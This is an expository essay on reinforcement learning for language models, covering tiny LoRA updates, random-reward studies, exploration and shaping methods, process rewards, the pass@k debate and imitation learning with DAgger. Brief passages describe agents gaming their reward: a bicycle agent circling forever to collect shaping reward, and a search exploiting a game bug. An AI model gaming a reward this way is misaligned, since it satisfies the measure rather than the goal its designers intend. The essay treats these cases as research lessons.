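If rewards carry few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in a small number of parameters. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes it possible to test this. It freezes each of the network's weight matrices, $W$, and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

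Thinking Machines trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a policy gradient on the GSM8K and MATH questions. Rank-1 updates reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter, as the bits argument predicts. On MATH, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update has 3 million parameters. The argument also predicts the result in supervised learning, where small updates fell behind full training once the dataset was too large for them.

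Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes random directions in which the model's weights can change and trains only how far to move along them. Many layers share the same trained distances. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Supervised learning |
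|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 15-point gain may be an overestimate. Another table in the same paper, with baselines from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, which makes the gain from training 13 parameters less than 4 points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

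Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The GSM8K runs made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts in all, so the verdicts could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The small size of the update is therefore weak evidence that the reward carried little information. It does show that this model needed only a tiny change to do much better. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, so the size of the necessary change depends on what a model has already learned in pretraining.

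Morris and colleagues argue that the supervised results are weak because supervised learning has to store every detail of its examples, relevant or not. Another possible explanation is that their supervised runs used solutions from the dataset instead of the model's own, so the model had to imitate someone else's writing.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They trained TinyLoRA updates to a student model using a teacher model's feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. This feedback can carry far more bits than a verdict, yet the student received 10% more reward in mathematics than one trained directly by reinforcement learning. A small update can therefore make good use of a dense signal if the signal concerns the model's own text. The students kept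 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, so tiny updates are also useful outside mathematics.

A small update also limits how much a model can memorise. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how far accuracy can fall between the training questions and new questions of the same kind. With many sampled answers per question and 95% confidence, the drop is at most about

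$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln 40}{2m}}$$

for an update of $C$ bits and $m$ training questions. With 208 bits and 7,500 questions, this comes to about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA update with 3 million parameters, the formula allows a drop of far more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

With so few parameters, training doesn't need a gradient. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a search instead. It tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. In tests on ten models from four families, the search did as well as GRPO or better on average when there were four or fewer parameters, with about 30% of the computation.

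They also tested the models with the most likely token chosen at every step, as many deployed models do. For the larger models, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, while GRPO used 101,000. GRPO can't train directly for this way of answering, which gives the search an advantage. Even so, 2,000 verdicts carry at most 2,000 bits, so GRPO had enough information in these runs but used it inefficiently.

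### Few bits, but about the goal

The main objection to the argument is that counting bits treats all information as equally valuable. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens and each carries 1 bit. Most of those bits concern wording, layout and the order of the steps, and only a few affect whether the answer is right. A verdict gives at most 1 bit, but that bit is about success. Over many attempts, the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

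This explains how a capable model can improve quickly from a few thousand verdicts, and why the improvement may be narrow. Verdicts on algebra problems contain no information about medieval history, while pretraining text covers both subjects. Ord similarly suggests that rewards carrying little information will reduce a model's breadth rather than its skill at the trained task.

Suppose a program keeps only the policy's correct answers and trains on them as if they were labels. The only new information is which answers the program kept, because the policy wrote all the text itself. Computing a loss on every token doesn't add more. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first update has the same direction as REINFORCE's.

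The limit on information holds despite this objection. A random network can't learn to speak French from a few thousand verdicts, even if every one is relevant, because French takes far more bits to specify. The objection also doesn't explain how a policy could improve when its rewards contain no information about the goal.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

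Random rewards carry zero bits about which answers are correct. A good answer is as likely as a bad one to get a positive advantage, so the average policy gradient is zero. Qwen models still improved when trained on random rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Because the limit is a percentage of a token's current probability, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain eight times as much in one update as one with a probability of 0.1. This can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

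Other researchers think the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems instead. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

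In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculated that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it, and they also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen-Math family. They propose that random rewards harm a strong model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

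In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect depends on how well the model already fits the task, which they measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The table gives some of their results, in percent correct. Operation and BBH are sets of reasoning problems, and neither model showed signs of having seen Operation before.

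| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Both models had a high pass@k on Operation, and both improved there with random rewards, so memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation. Where pass@k was low, bad rewards usually had no effect or did harm, while correct rewards still helped. In one exception, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on a set of synthetic logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues class as a poor fit. Correct rewards raised it to 42.6%.

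Rewarding Qwen only for correct formatting raised its MATH-500 score to 55.3%, almost as high as with random rewards. About half of the 30-point gain from rewarding correct answers therefore required no information about which answers were right. Pass@k helps predict when such gains will occur, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind them.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its answers. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. They then trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

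| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version improved more in both cases with the same signal, so the difference must come from the model. The best runs are less remarkable than they look, because picking the best of 16 runs by its test score adds up to $\log_2 16$, or 4, bits of information about the right answers, which the random rewards did not contain. This procedure resembles Kulkarni and colleagues' search, since random training generates the settings and test scores determine which one is kept. The average gains involve no such selection, and 13.7 points is still substantial.

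The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on each update. It notes that the gains Shao and colleagues found mostly disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition, and it warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. A rise in a test score therefore doesn't measure how much a policy learned from its reward. The number of bits in the reward limits how much the policy can learn from it, but the policy may also score higher by getting better at using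 what it already knows.

### Ord's forecast

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord expects further progress to require much more computation because rewards carry so little information. He used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more computation when it answered raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown in the charts, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computation to match that second improvement.

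These increases added little to the total training computation while reinforcement learning was a small part of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. In October 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to this point and that another tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

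Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Ord's curves come mainly from one company and one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart. The continued rapid improvement of models in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it also reflects changes in pretraining, training methods and the length of answers. A proper test would increase only the computation for reinforcement learning.

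Smaller experiments from 2026 suggest that returns may not follow one fixed curve. Kulkarni and colleagues' search matched GRPO's accuracy with about a fiftieth as many answers, but only for updates with a handful of parameters. The starting model can matter just as much. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

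## Exploration when rewards are rare

A learner *exploits* when it takes the action that has worked best so far, and *explores* when it tries something else in case that works better. In Sutton and Barto's ten-action problems, acting at random on one step in ten was usually enough to find the best action, because the learner only had to try it once to see its reward.

Random steps are much less useful when success takes a long run of correct actions. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each of 20 steps. It follows its habit 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, so it departs from its habit with probability 0.05 at each step. If success requires departing at one particular step and following the habit at the rest, the agent succeeds about once in 53 attempts. If success requires departing at five particular steps, it succeeds about once in 7 million. Choosing every action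 at random would cut this to about once in a million, but the agent would make no use of anything it had learned.

Most remedies either add rewards before the end of the task or start the agent closer to success.

### Rewards for getting closer

The first remedy is *shaping*, which adds extra reward along the way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave the agent extra reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

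If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. An agent that earns 1 point per metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away, gets about 40 points per lap and can keep circling forever. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a related problem, in which small rewards for staying balanced add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

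Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general solution in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

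Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, no matter what the agent did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from that starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal.

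Individual shaping rewards can still look wrong. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent stands still 100 metres away. It gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1 point, at every step. If it stands still forever, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Going straight to the goal earns the same discounted total in shaping rewards, so the two behaviours differ only in the original reward for reaching the goal.

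Potential-based shaping helps methods that learn from every step, such as temporal-difference learning. It is equivalent to starting the learner with $\Phi$ as its estimate of each state's value. A perfect potential would equal the return that the best policy gets from each state, and the agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would not need to train the agent, but even a rough guess can greatly reduce the number of attempts the agent needs.

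This kind of shaping has no effect on GRPO. All the answers in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. GRPO can learn from the extra reward only if a failed answer keeps some of it at the end. The theorem doesn't cover such partial credit, so adding it can change which answer is best.

The theorem also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise their guidance during training. If a state's potential rises from 2 to 5 between the agent's arrival and its departure, the two terms cancel only if the program stores the value it used on arrival and subtracts that one.

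### Rewards for novelty

A designer who doesn't know which states are close to success can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar ones. The simplest novelty bonus shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows. For example, if the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, it is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting works poorly when the agent sees through a camera, because almost every image differs slightly from all earlier ones. In the 2010s, researchers turned to prediction errors instead. In one version, a network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is worse. Another version, random network distillation (RND, 2018), uses two networks. The first has fixed random parameters and turns each image into a list of numbers, and the second learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions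 improve for kinds of images it has seen often, so a large error suggests the agent has reached somewhere new.

These bonuses can fail when an agent sees random images, which is known as the noisy-television problem. An agent that finds a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching the screen. Counting would not help, because even a screen of 100 black or white dots has $2^{100}$ possible pictures, so almost every picture would be new. RND avoids predicting the next picture, but Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that it can still rate random observations as novel for a long time.

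Mhammedi and Cohan criticize novelty bonuses mainly for wasting training. By the time a policy has learned to reach a new room in a game, the room's bonus has faded, so the policy has to learn to go somewhere else. They argue that exploration only requires reaching each new place, and that learning to get there reliably can come later.

### Search first, train later

Go-With-Uncertainty doesn't train a policy while it explores. It runs groups of copies of a game and takes mostly random actions in each copy for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the saved state of the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group, using the RND error to break ties. If every copy in a group loses a life, the program returns them to earlier saved states and tries again.

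Saving progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose a level has five jumps in a row, and random actions complete each jump one time in ten. An agent that always restarts from the beginning needs about 100,000 attempts on average to complete all five, while one that saves the game after each jump needs about 50.

The search produces recordings of successful play, not a policy that can play by itself. In a second phase, the program places an agent near the end of a recording and trains it with PPO to finish from there. As the agent improves, the program moves the starting point further back, so the next reward is never far away.

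Mhammedi and Cohan tested the method on three Atari games with rare rewards. In the table, BYOL-Hindsight is a newer novelty-bonus method than RND, and Go-Explore is an earlier method that also returns to saved states.

| Average score | RND | BYOL-Hindsight | Go-Explore | New method, search only | New method, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | about 14,500 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
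| Pitfall! | −3 | about 16,200 | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | about 2,300 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The older methods' scores come from their own papers, so the conditions differ somewhat. For example, Go-Explore had the advantage of exploring a version of the games without randomness. Mhammedi and Cohan's search still depended on a measure of novelty, and it failed on Montezuma's Revenge when they stopped using the RND error to choose among copies. The search also found a previously unknown bug in that game, and they had to add a rule to stop the search from exploiting it.

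The method also worked on simulated robots that saw only images. The trained policies drove in a nail with a hammer 100% of the time, opened a door 98% of the time and moved a ball to a target 95% of the time. During the search, the robot hand also earned a point for first touching the object, so rewards were less rare than in the tasks themselves. A copy that lost contact counted as dead. The second phase used only the reward for completing the task and took far more computation than the search.

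All of this depends on restoring saved states exactly, which is possible in simulators and with language models but rarely with physical robots.

### Models that settle too early

A language model can also explore within a single task, by trying actions and reading the results. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple search problems. In one, a model explores a tree, and each query reveals the value of one point. Some branches start with high values but soon stop improving, while others start low and end with the highest values.

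With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a point worth 58% of the maximum on average. A few lines of code that picked each point at random, favoring promising branches, reached 94%. With 60 queries, GPT-5 scored 77% and the simple code 97%. A smaller model, when examined closely, chose a branch and followed it to the end, even when the values were poor. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's score with 36 queries from 67% to 53%.

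Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that an ideal explorer would gain nothing from splitting queries in their tasks, so the models were exploring badly rather than running out of queries. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Problems a model almost never solves

During training, a language model explores by sampling several answers to each question. If they all fail, GRPO makes no update. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to avoid this. They collected 256 mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had failed all 128 attempts.

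Failing 128 times in a row doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of doing so. When Qu and colleagues tested the model again, 0.6% of its attempts at these problems succeeded. Ordinary GRPO training on the same problems raised this to 13.6%, so a few lucky successes were enough for the model to start learning on some of them.

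Qu and colleagues then tried to make the model's answers more varied. They added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. The model's choices became increasingly random, but it solved no more problems than it did with ordinary training. Letting rare tokens gain probability faster had much the same effect. Even a little extra randomness can ruin a long answer. If it adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only about 1 in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens will contain no such mistake.

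In another experiment, rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded made the results worse. This reward gives failed attempts a share of the credit for a success, so the rare successful attempt stands out less. It also gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

Another idea was to add easier problems so that the model might learn skills it could use on the hard ones. The table shows results for the hard problems and for HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition used to test whether the gains carry over to other problems. It also includes POPE, a method proposed by Qu and colleagues that uses partial solutions.

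| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard and 256 easier problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| POPE, hard and 256 easier problems | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
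| POPE, hard and 1,000 easier problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Including easier problems in training improved the HMMT score but reduced progress on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which updates mostly improve tasks that already earn rewards and hold back the others. They tested this explanation by training on just one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem slowed it less.

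POPE gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. For each problem, Qu and colleagues chose the shortest opening, from a few candidates, that let the untrained model succeed at least once. The model then trained on the problem both with and without the opening. The updates applied only to the model's own continuations, so it never learned to copy the human text. Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions instead gave a success rate of 2% on the hard problems.

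POPE raised the success rate for a single attempt by only two percentage points over ordinary training when the mix contained no easier problems. Its advantage was much larger when the mix included 1,000 easier problems, where it reached 14.0%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training.

Learning to solve problems with a hint is of little use if the model still fails without one. Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over because the model often revisits the hint and reworks earlier steps, so it practises from points it could have reached by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

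### Credit for partial success

POPE needs a written solution to start from. With a *process reward*, the model starts from the beginning and gets credit for correct steps along the way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a process reward on a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Another language model checked each attempt for five key steps of the known solution and gave larger rewards for later steps.

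The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one already trained on the correct solution, and one trained to avoid it. The table shows how often each version solved the problem.

| Version | Before | Reward for the answer only | Reward for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

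Clay and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to do something it almost never does if the reward is detailed and accurate enough. The original model improved dramatically, but it already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts. The average reward of the version that started at 0% rose to about 0.6, so it learned to complete some of the steps, but it never reached the answer. The test also used the same problem for training and evaluation, with a grader that had access to the solution. Deciding which steps deserve credit would be much harder on a problem nobody has solved.

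A sparse reward can also work when the starting rate is low. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time at first, about as often as the other model solved the AIME problem. With a reward only for the full quotation, it reached 99.9%.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached 10% with that reward, but nearly 50% with a reward for getting close to the quotation. However, a version that had already learned the quotation ended up producing the exact words less often with the closeness reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near miss scored almost as high as an exact match.

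Partial credit can also reward the wrong behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes trying to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software. The model was trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of reported bugs, and received a reward only if the project's tests passed. The first run collapsed within 30 steps, and the model's answers shrank to about four tokens.

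Over several more runs, Verma changed the training settings and added rewards for longer answers, running commands, producing output and editing code. The last run was stable for 146 steps, but the model didn't get better at fixing bugs. Its average reward was 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The extra rewards gave GRPO differences between attempts to learn from, but they measured activity rather than progress toward a fix.

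Verma also blames the small number of tasks and the model's size. Several settings changed at once, so the runs can't show how much each factor mattered. They are also weak evidence about larger models or tasks with more informative feedback.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, which allows $k$ attempts at each problem.

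The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 10% to 50%. But with 32 attempts per problem, the original model scores $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%, while the trained one still scores 50%. The curves can cross like this only if training made success less likely on some problems.

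Yue and colleagues conclude that the original models could already produce the successful reasoning seen in the trained versions. They found that *distillation*, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, could extend the range of problems a model solves.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared one 32-billion-parameter model with its trained version and had another language model judge the reasoning. The trained version scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

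Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of the six problems that they could judge. Programming problems are also hard to pass by luck, because the code has to satisfy every test. The original models overtook the trained ones there too.

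Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. The proof assumes that groups of attempts are large and that correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning. These reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.494, so the average advantage is +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common. But if no attempt uses correct reasoning, there is none to reinforce, so the proof doesn't show that GRPO can produce reasoning that was absent before.

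The evidence since then is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite one team that found gains in ordinary pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. In the POPE experiments, ordinary training on hard problems raised the share of HMMT problems that the model solved within 16 attempts from 53% to 64%. These problems were outside the training set, but the original model might have caught up with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues found that original models sometimes needed hundreds. In the AIME test with process rewards, the model found solutions that differed from the reference, though it could sometimes solve the problem before training. Verma argues, like Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do.

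The disagreement is partly about what counts as already having an ability. A policy that picks at random can open the 20-choice lock if it gets millions of attempts, but few people would say it knows the code. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would include a correct solution given enough attempts, and they chose limits such as 128 and 1,024 because that many attempts are practical to run. A model that goes from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in two has gained a new ability for most practical purposes, even if it could in principle have given the same answer before.

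Any ceiling found in these experiments applies to a particular starting model, reward and amount of training. By the end of 2026, language models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the limits of the models that Yue and colleagues tested don't apply to language models in general. We can't tell from those proofs what reinforcement learning contributed, because the newer models also differed in their pretraining, their size and the computation they used to answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might allow reinforcement learning to produce new kinds of reasoning.

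## Learning from demonstrations

A teacher who can already do a task can give a learner the right actions instead of scores for its attempts. *Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use such demonstrations. It treats each situation the expert faced as a question and the expert's action as the answer, then trains the policy by supervised learning. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the usual loss is

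$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the action the expert took in state $s_{i,t}$. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. Language models minimise the same loss in pretraining, with human text as the demonstration.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes two advantages of learning from demonstrations. The designer doesn't have to write a reward function, which helps with tasks such as robotic grasping that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. The learner also doesn't have to explore, which is why one demonstration was enough for the 20-choice lock.

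But, as with Barto and Dietterich's highway driver, the recordings don't show how to recover from mistakes the expert never made, so another thousand hours of the same good driving would barely help.

### How one slip spoils an episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this gap can degrade performance. Suppose the cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If the clone met only those situations, it would make $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average in an episode of $T$ steps. But a mistake can lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it may get every later step wrong.

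Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation. The clone makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

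For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the sum is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if every slip cost a single step.

This calculation assumes that slips are equally likely at every step, and the worst case is about twice as bad. Suppose a clone goes wrong at the very first step in one episode out of ten, and would make no other mistakes in the expert's situations. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses 0.1 × 100, or 10, steps per episode. Ross and Bagnell's general bound allows exactly this much. If $J$ is a policy's expected return and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

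$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon T^2$$

Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound.

Not every slip is so expensive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road $u$ is small, because a good driver steers back within a few steps. Beside a cliff it can be as large as $T$. Tasks with a small $u$ are *recoverable*, and for them a much better bound holds:

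$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le u\,\varepsilon' T$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. With $u = 1$ and an error rate of 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 0.1 instead of 10.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. At first the expert takes every step, then the learner takes the first step and the expert the rest, then the learner takes the first two, and so on until the learner takes all $T$ steps. Each replacement affects performance only if the learner would choose differently from the expert at that step, which happens with probability $\varepsilon'$ on average. When it does, performance drops by at most $u$.

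Cloning can still fail on a task where mistakes are recoverable. The better bound requires a low error rate in the situations the learner encounters, but cloning reduces errors only in those the expert encountered. The learner has to know how to recover from its mistakes, and the expert's recordings don't teach that.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing data:

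1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included. In early rounds the program may let the expert take some of the steps, so that the policy gets further.
3. For every situation in these runs, the expert names the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
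5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy's error rate in the situations it encounters is close to the best that any single policy could achieve on all the data from the training runs. If the network is too simple to do well on those data, the guarantee still allows a high error rate.

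One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person steered, and a linear controller learned to predict the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps from the person, because the laps were much alike. With DAgger and one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

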